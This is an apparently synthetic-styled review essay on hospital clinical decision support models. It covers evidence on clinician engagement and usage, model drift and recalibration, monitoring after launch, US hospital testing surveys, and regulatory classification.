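Automatic delivery has the best support, since the head-to-head studies agree with the 2005 review. The evidence for demanding a reason is much weaker. Its very large odds ratio depends on a feature that only 3% of the unsuccessful systems had, and the direct comparisons didn't confirm it. Demanding a reason can also be dangerous. In one trial that Roshanov and colleagues describe, an alert that was very hard to override stopped 57% of risky drug combinations, compared with 13% when pharmacists phoned the doctor. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed needed treatment for four patients.

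Judging from the percentages, about two-thirds of systems succeeded when their developers ran the trial, compared with about a third when outsiders did. This may be partly bias, since developers may choose favourable outcomes or leave disappointing trials unpublished. But developers also know how to fit the system into clinical work, and those on site can fix problems that frustrate nurses. The clinicians who used TREWS valued that kind of contact, so part of this odds ratio may reflect engagement that nobody recorded as consultation.

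### Whether clinicians used the systems

A system can fail these tests either because clinicians never opened it or because they followed its advice and nothing improved. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) found 443 controlled studies of voluntary systems, but only 55 (12.4%) reported how often clinicians used them. On average, clinicians used a system at 34.2% of the opportunities (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%). Even when a study counted anyone who had tried the system once as a user, the figure was only 65.6%.

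Kouri and colleagues coded 52 features, including whether developers had consulted local users during planning or introduction. Neither consultation nor a formal analysis of the ward's workflow appears in their final statistical model. Two other features predicted use. One was a formal check that the patient data the system needed were available and of good quality, and the other was a plan for obstacles the software couldn't remove, such as the cost of a drug. The data check was associated with about 3.4 times the odds of use, which would raise use from 33% to 63%, but the confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 8.9.

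Clinicians often know about both kinds of problem. Consultation might therefore increase use only when it uncovers these problems and someone fixes them. The study can't test this idea, and it describes the model as exploratory. Three-quarters of the studies took place in outpatient clinics, and an unused reminder there has little in common with an alert on a ward at night.

More recent work has not settled the question. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, a September 2025 article, still relies on the 2013 meta-regression for the features of effective systems. It cites a 2020 meta-analysis for the overall effect of decision support, which raised the share of patients who got the recommended care by only 5.8 percentage points.

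### The emergency medicine review

*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for engagement. It reviews 23 studies, 18 of which had enough detail about implementation to compare. It calls engagement "a core determinant of adoption success" and reports smoother integration and more trust in projects that involved front-line staff. It also says five of the 18 studies used a formal implementation framework, a structured list of the conditions that help or hinder a new tool, though its table names a framework for only three.

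The main examples cited of failure without clinician engagement are a model that predicts mental health admissions and another that predicts which tests and treatments a patient will need. Researchers had tested both only on old records, so no clinician had the chance to adopt or reject them. These examples therefore can't show what happens when developers leave clinicians out.

The review's table of implementation details is also unreliable. Seven of its 18 rows appear to describe a different study from the one they name. For instance, the row for a falls alert lists a 95% cut in keystrokes, but that result belongs to a data-entry tool for triage nurses. The row for that tool describes a heart monitor. An eighth row is for an article that did not test a tool. The table below covers the other ten studies.

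| Tool | Staff involvement reported | How far the tool got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest pain diagnosis (RAPIDx AI) | Clinicians, computing staff and patients | Live in 12 departments, within a trial |
| Urinary infection risk | Emergency doctors and laboratory staff | Live |
| Severe COVID-19 risk | Managers and front-line staff | Live in 12 hospitals |
| Aortic dissection alert | 14 doctors | Simulation |
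| Planned risk tool | Doctors, by interview and survey | Not yet in use |
| Heart attack alarm | None specified | Live |
| Wording for scan requests | None specified | Live pilot |
| Admission forecast from triage notes | Limited | Live |
| Mental health admission forecast | None specified | Old records only |
| Forecast of tests and treatments | None specified | Old records only |

Three of the five tools with clear staff involvement went live, and so did three of the five with little or none on record. The heart attack alarm cut the median time from arrival to treatment of the blocked artery from 69 to 61 minutes, although its paper doesn't describe any staff engagement. This pattern doesn't support calling engagement a "determinant" of use, but ten studies are far too few to show that it makes no difference. A paper that doesn't mention clinicians may also have had several among its authors.

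Saleem and colleagues did not assess the studies' risk of bias, and they acknowledge that few of the live evaluations systematically measured adoption. Knowing that a system went live is a poor substitute for measuring its adoption. Their milder conclusion, that a high AUC doesn't guarantee adoption, has much better support, including from the Epic and Duke experiences.

### Why engagement and success might go together anyway

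Hospitals with more money can pay nurses to attend design meetings, but they can also pay for better software, training and someone to answer alerts. Suppose 100 rich hospitals and 100 poor ones each have one system, clinicians use 60% of the systems in the rich hospitals and 20% in the poor ones, and engagement has no effect. If 80 of the rich hospitals and 20 of the poor ones engage their staff, clinicians will use 52% of the systems with engagement and 28% of those without it. A researcher who ignored money would conclude that engagement nearly doubles use.

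The 2013 meta-regression offers weak evidence of this. Well-known centres for medical computing ran 41% of the successful trials and 31% of the unsuccessful ones, though chance could explain the gap. Roshanov and colleagues could not adjust for leadership, institutional support or ease of use because they could not measure them.

Confounding can also hide a real benefit. Developers may consult staff most carefully when they expect resistance. If engagement only brought these difficult projects up to the average, it would look useless. Something similar may have happened with additional programmes, such as educational sessions. In the meta-regression, systems that came with one seemed less likely to succeed (odds ratio 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 1.09). But in Van de Velde and colleagues' direct comparisons, adding such programmes for professionals improved adherence slightly.

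Unpublished failures distort the comparison in a way that is hard to predict. *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* (Rostam Niakan Kalhori, Haghi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies of electronic warning systems and found that they reported development history and system failures poorly, and a comparison needs both. Suppose that 60 of 100 projects that engage clinicians succeed and 40 of 100 others do, a true gap of 20 points. If every success is published, along with half of the failures among engaged projects but only a quarter of the other failures, because a team that spent a year with ward staff has more to write about, the published success rates would be 75% and 73%.

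The reviews also count different activities as engagement. The 2013 definition covers consultation on the system's recommendations, but not on who receives an alert or when. The 2022 definition covers any consultation during planning or introduction, so a single meeting and two years of co-design both count as "yes". The emergency medicine review includes the 14 doctors who tried the aortic dissection tool on written cases, although they were mainly research participants. Mixing consultation with co-production would probably hide the benefit if only the more demanding kinds of engagement work.

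### Group model building at Duke

In *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*, Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) instead ask staff to work out why a score goes unused. Their protocol describes a study at Duke's hospitals, where front-line nurses had ignored 86% of NEWS alerts. The main hospital replaced NEWS with its own machine-learning score, which shows charge nurses a red, yellow or green category at shift changes. A smaller hospital in the group kept NEWS.

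The method, group model building, comes from system dynamics, the study of how causes and effects feed back on one another over time. Developers, managers and users of the two scores attended three online sessions of up to two hours each. In the first, ten staff listed what helps or hinders use and ranked the items by importance. In the second, staff from each hospital and the developers met separately and drew graphs of how those factors change, with lines for what they hoped, expected and feared. In the third, everyone worked on a diagram of causes. A loop in such a diagram might show distrust of the score leading to late data entry, which makes the score less accurate and increases distrust.

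The researchers are now turning the diagram into a simulation with stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and flows, which are the rates at which they change. In an invented example, the stock is the share of nurses who use a score. If 10% of non-users start each month and 15% of users stop, use settles at 10/(10 + 15), or 40%. If only 5% of users stop each month, it settles at 67%. If every nurse tried the score once but neither rate changed, use would drift back to 40%.

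The study could help a hospital choose what to fix, but it won't show whether engagement increases use. It has no control group, and its questionnaires measure whether participants find the score acceptable, suitable and feasible, not how often they respond to it. Staff who volunteer for up to six hours of meetings may also be unusually interested. The sessions are complete and the analysis is still under way.

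### A trial that would isolate engagement

Roshanov and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials that compare a system with and without one feature, though they doubt that anyone could run one for something like a hospital's culture. A programme of meetings is easier to assign than a culture. The trial sketched in the previous section would give every hospital the same model and vary only the preparation. But hospitals in the engagement group would also get extra attention, so any benefit could come from that attention, from better settings, or from staff feeling that the system is theirs. A third group would help to separate these effects.

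| Group | Who chooses the threshold, the recipients and the response | How staff spend the preparation time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | The supplier | Training |
| Borrowed | Ward staff at a paired hospital in the engagement group | Training |
| Engagement | The hospital's own ward staff | Meetings to make these choices, then training |

All three groups would get the same budget and number of paid staff hours, and would go live on the same day. If the borrowed group did better than the standard group, that would suggest ward staff choose better settings than suppliers do. If the engagement group did better still, the extra benefit would come from taking part, or from settings that suit the hospital. The trial would need to pair hospitals of similar size and staffing before assigning them to groups, so that the borrowed settings were at least workable.

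Hospitals that choose a high threshold will have fewer alerts and may answer a larger share of them for that reason alone, so that share should not be the main outcome. The researchers should run the model in the background with one fixed threshold for every hospital, and count how many of the patients above it get a bedside assessment within an hour. They should also record what staff changed in the meetings, how much time the alerts take, and whether ward staff still respond after two years.

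Such a trial is feasible if its main outcome is use. Suppose engagement raises the share of patients assessed within an hour from 35% to 50%, each hospital contributes 200 patients, and a tenth of the variation lies between hospitals. About 18 hospitals per group, or 54 in all, would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 18% among high-risk patients would take far more hospitals, about 73 per group, even with 500 patients per hospital and only a hundredth of the variation between hospitals. The smaller trial should still count deaths, mainly to check for harm.

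## Checking a model after launch, and the clinician's part in it

A trial shows how a model performs over a year or two, but a hospital may keep the model for ten. In that time the hospital's patients, treatments and record system change, and the model can become less accurate even though nobody has changed its formula. Drift is any such change that alters a model's performance.

### Why a model gets worse

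*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* illustrates how much accuracy a model can lose in under ten years. Researchers trained a sepsis model on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010, then ran it on patients from 2017 to 2019. About 11 in every 100 of the later patients had sepsis. The model missed one more of those 11 and gave seven more false alarms among the other 89, compared with its results in the earlier period.

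The usual causes of drift are changes in the patients, new treatments and changes in preventive care, according to *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*. Changes in record-keeping can also cause it. For example, if a hospital buys monitors that store the breathing rate in a different part of the record, the model may treat every breathing rate as missing.

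Moving a model to another hospital can change all of these at once, which may be why the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model needed such different cutoffs in different health systems. Wong and colleagues think part of the variation comes from where sepsis begins. At Emory, 72% of cases started in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan, and sepsis that starts later in a hospital stay is harder to predict. A model could therefore get worse if its hospital began to take more complicated patients from elsewhere.

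The Covid-19 pandemic caused much faster changes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's model. The model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before the hospitals' first Covid patients, and 21% three weeks after. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The study did not measure accuracy, but nurses had to deal with the alerts whether or not they were correct.

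A hospital that tracks only the AUC can miss drift. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* tested models that predict death after surgery. During the pandemic, the AUC of the gradient-boosted models hardly changed, but the trade-off between finding the patients who died and raising false alarms became much worse.

### When the warning works

A useful model also changes the outcomes that people later use to judge it. This is intervention bias again, but now the model's own alerts cause it.

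Suppose a model divides 1,000 patients into 100 with a predicted 40% risk of death and 900 with a predicted 2% risk. Before launch, 40 patients in the first group and 18 in the second die, so the predictions are exactly right. The hospital then sends an alert for every patient above 30%, and the response prevents half of the predicted deaths in the high-risk group. Now 20 of those 100 patients die, and the model appears to predict twice their true risk.

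If a data team mistakes this for drift, it might recalibrate the model to predict 20% for the same patients. Those patients would then no longer reach the alert threshold, the extra care would stop, and deaths would return to 40.

| | Before launch | After launch | After recalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted risk, 100 high-risk patients | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Staff get an alert | No | Yes | No |
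| Deaths among the 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Deaths among the other 900 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The model has its worst AUC in the period when it saves 20 lives.

The opposite can also happen. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited most.

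Accuracy statistics would not reveal this harm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that when everyone is treated, 70 of 100 patients with slow tumours and 50 of 100 with fast ones survive six months. If the patients with fast tumours go untreated, only 30 of them survive. The 20 extra deaths widen the difference in survival between the two groups, so the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

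Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that a model with good calibration both before and after launch is useless for decisions. If its predictions for each kind of patient still match the outcomes, the model has not changed those outcomes. The simplified case has one yes-or-no treatment, one yes-or-no fact about the patient, and a hospital that previously treated everybody alike. Real wards are more complicated, but the result is a good reason not to treat stable calibration as proof of success.

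Calibration among patients who never trigger an alert can help distinguish between the two explanations. In the example, the 2% prediction is still right after launch, because nobody acts on it. If the low predictions had also become inaccurate, a change in the patients or the records would be the more likely explanation. This check isn't conclusive, since drift might affect only the sickest patients.

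### Tests, repairs and withdrawal

Hospitals can find many faults before launch by running the model on their own past records and then in a silent trial. Replacing a live model is harder. Ideally, the four health systems that tested Epic's second version would have run both versions silently, but their staff depended on the alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend local testing and rules that silence repeat alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the number of alerts substantially but did not make each one more accurate.

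After launch, a hospital can check the model's inputs, its output and its results. Yan and colleagues describe how the PREDICT programme in Toronto does this. Every night, software compares the past month's inputs and predictions with those from the model's development. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the share of surgical patients fell from 50% to 20%, for example, the divergence would be about 0.07. The software also counts missing and out-of-range values. These checks are most useful for a model that predicts death within six months, because the hospital has to wait half a year for its first results.

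Metrics alone don't show whether a change in a model's performance matters to patients. Yan and colleagues suggest that the clinical team decide how low sensitivity or positive predictive value can fall before somebody must adjust the model.

Alert counts show trouble sooner than accuracy figures do. The invented hospital with one critical-care nurse expected 60 alerts in ten days, which would catch 12 of 20 deteriorating patients. If alerts arrive independently, the ten-day count will fall between about 45 and 75 in 95% of periods, so a count of 90 almost certainly means something has changed. The sensitivity of 60% is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 78%. If the model caught only eight of the next 20 patients, the drop could still be due to chance.

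Clinicians can learn more from those 20 patients by reading the records of the ones the model missed. Suppose the critical-care nurse reads eight of these records and finds no breathing rate in five, although ward nurses had measured it. The new monitors caused this fault, which a nightly count of missing values should also catch. The nurse's review is more valuable when the data are complete and the model still fails, for instance because the patients were confused in a way that no field in the record captures. She has to start from a list of everyone who deteriorated, because reviewing only the alerts would leave out the patients the model missed.

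When a model does need repair, *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends starting with the smallest change. Recalibration keeps the formula and adjusts its output:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The intercept a moves every prediction up or down, and the slope b spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. If 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome, the team can leave b at 1 and choose a to multiply everyone's odds by 2.25. A patient with a predicted risk of 40% then moves to 60%. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC does too, but more patients cross the alert threshold.

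*Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* tested a more flexible recalibration method at several sites. It reduced the deep learning models' Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, by 76% to 94%. The reduction was probably so large partly because the models were very poorly calibrated at first. Before recalibration, one model flagged more than 98% of the patients who did not have a kidney injury at a threshold of 50%.

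If the model has also become worse at ranking patients, the team has to retrain it on newer data. But the newer data contain intervention bias from the old alerts, a problem that Yan and colleagues call an open research question. They expect some models to be usable for only a limited time, either because nobody can repair them or because a better model or a change in care makes them obsolete.

### Who notices a failing model

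The documented failures differ in who discovered them.

| Model | What went wrong | Who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan, 2020 | Too many alerts early in the pandemic | Nurses |
| Penn Medicine's model of death among cancer patients | Predictions 7 percentage points worse during the pandemic | A routine technical check |
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | Missed two-thirds of sepsis cases | University of Michigan researchers |
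| A commercial model for choosing patients for extra care | Underestimated how ill Black patients were | Researchers with 49,618 patients' data |

Michigan paused its sepsis alerts less than four weeks after its first Covid patient, because nurses had said there were too many. A later count across 24 hospitals confirmed that alerts had risen sharply.

At Penn Medicine, the model prompts doctors to talk with cancer patients about their treatment and end-of-life wishes. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the model's decline, told KFF Health News (*Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*) that it failed to prompt this discussion hundreds of times. Some of those patients may have had chemotherapy they didn't need. Clinicians were badly placed to find this fault because a doctor who gets no prompt has no reason to suspect one.

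*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, similarly notes that clinicians see the sepsis model's alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge its calibration across a population. The review also describes the commercial model, which used past spending on health care as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were just as ill, so the model selected too few Black patients for extra help, a pattern nobody could have seen from a single patient's score.

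Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest how to divide the work. Ward staff will notice when a model interrupts them too often, and they need to be able to tell someone with the authority to switch it off. Finding the patients a model misses requires data on all patients, so that is a job for analysts, with clinicians helping to explain the results. Few guidelines give clinicians any part in monitoring, and *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* calls for more guidance on how to do the monitoring itself.

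### How many American hospitals test their models

In the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey, 69% of 2,203 US hospitals used predictive models, and 57% used models built into the electronic record (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

The year before, the government's health technology office, ASTP (2025), had reported that 71% of hospitals used models connected to the record. The drop since then is probably larger than any actual decline in use, because the newer survey worded the question differently and counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, while the older figure left them out.

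The newest figures on testing are from 2024. ASTP asked hospitals that used predictive models whether they had evaluated most of them, only a few, or none. Testing for bias means checking whether a model works worse for some groups of patients.

| Type of check | Any models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
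| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | – | – | 79% | 58% |

A study by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* gave lower figures. According to the University of Minnesota's summary, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. These hospitals used their own data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The study drew on the 2023 survey, and its figures are close to those for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so the two sources seem to differ mainly in what they count.

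In a 2024 survey, about two in five hospitals with predictive models did not report monitoring most of them after launch. The true share may be higher, because only 51% of hospitals responded, usually through the chief information officer, and a hospital could count a single check of the AUC as an evaluation. For each kind of check, 15% to 21% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had done it.

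Richer hospitals and those with more technical expertise were more likely to test their models, according to the University of Minnesota. Hospitals that depend most on a supplier's accuracy figures may therefore be the least able to check them.

Of the hospitals surveyed, 66% named a committee for predictive models as responsible for evaluating them, 60% named department heads, and only 41% named computing staff (hospitals could name several groups). The published categories don't include ward nurses or doctors, so the survey can't show how often the people who receive the alerts help evaluate the models.

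### Feedback to the staff who use the model

There is very little evidence that regular feedback keeps staff using a model. Yan and colleagues list audit and feedback among the ways to encourage clinicians to act on predictions, but report no results. No published study appears to have compared wards that get regular reports on a model with wards that don't.

The closest evidence comes from projects that combined feedback with other measures. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins valued meetings with the developers of TREWS, and managers in New Jersey thought early results had persuaded staff. Neither project tested feedback separately or showed that it kept staff responding years later.

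Feedback could also discourage people. If the invented hospital tells its nurse that 12 of her last 60 alerts were correct, she may conclude that the other 48 visits were a waste of time. But some of those patients may have stayed well because she came. A report that also described what she found and did on those visits would give a fairer picture of her work and the model, though it would take someone time to write.

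### Measuring the benefit of a model that keeps changing

Updating a model also makes it harder to measure whether its alerts help. Stanford's researchers compared patients who scored just below 65 with those who scored just above it. This works if a score of 65 means the same thing throughout the study. But after an update in June, a patient who scores 64 in July might have scored 70 in May. Each new score also depends on the results of earlier patients used in the update, which breaks the usual assumption that patients don't affect one another's treatment.

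Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, propose a way around this. They want to estimate the effect of an intervention at a given score r:

effect at r = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R = r]

Here R is the patient's score, Y(1) is the outcome with the intervention, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and E is the average over patients with that score. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient, so researchers need to find comparable patients.

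The method calculates the score each patient would have had under every version of the model and threshold so far. Patients with similar sets of scores are comparable, regardless of when they arrived. Because many versions give nearly the same scores, the method condenses them into a few summary numbers. It then fits one curve for outcomes with the intervention and another for outcomes without it, and averages the gap between the curves among patients whose current score is close to r.

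Updates can even help. If the referral threshold rises from 10% to 15% during the study, a patient with a 12% risk gets a referral before the change, but a similar patient after it does not.

So far, the researchers have tested the method only in simulations. In one, a heart-disease prevention programme had room for 30% of patients. The threshold started at 10%, and updates after every 100 patients raised it to about 18%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that a referral increased attendance by 24.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8), when the true effect was 24.7. The method was less accurate when the model changed. In a simulation with regular recalibration, it estimated an effect of 13.2 points when the true effect was 9.0, although the confidence interval included the true value.

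The researchers advise hospitals to wait before the first update and to keep changes small and infrequent, because a model that adapts too quickly follows random noise. A hospital would also have to keep every old version of its model.

Like the Stanford study, the method works only if staff can't move a patient across the threshold, so it can't be used with the Danish score, which they can adjust. It also assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. That is reasonable for a prevention programme with enough places, but not for a ward with one critical-care nurse, where an alert that sends her to one patient keeps her away from the others.

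### What the rules require

Regulators generally treat prediction software as a medical device, and the rules depend on its purpose. Si and colleagues compared how three systems might classify the same tools in June 2026. A higher class brings stricter requirements, but American classes don't correspond exactly to European ones.

| | Online calculator of ten-year heart risk | Automatic sepsis alert in a hospital |
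| --- | --- | --- |
| Great Britain | Class I | Class IIa or IIb |
| European Union | Class IIa | Class IIb |
| United States | Exempt if it meets four legal criteria | Class II |

These are examples, since the actual class depends on the exact purpose the supplier claims, and Britain is reforming its rules. Software that counts as a device needs a plan for monitoring it after launch, recording incidents and making updates. Those duties fall mainly on the supplier, but the supplier can't do them well without the hospital's help, because the hospital has the data on patient outcomes.

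*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after launch. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, still lists such monitoring among four critical gaps in American regulation.

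The most specific new standard for American hospitals is optional. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI that covers monitoring and safety validation, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Hospitals that apply will need to fund this work every year, as will suppliers that want to keep their software on the market. Si and colleagues warn that even an accurate tool is unlikely to stay in use without a realistic plan to pay for it.
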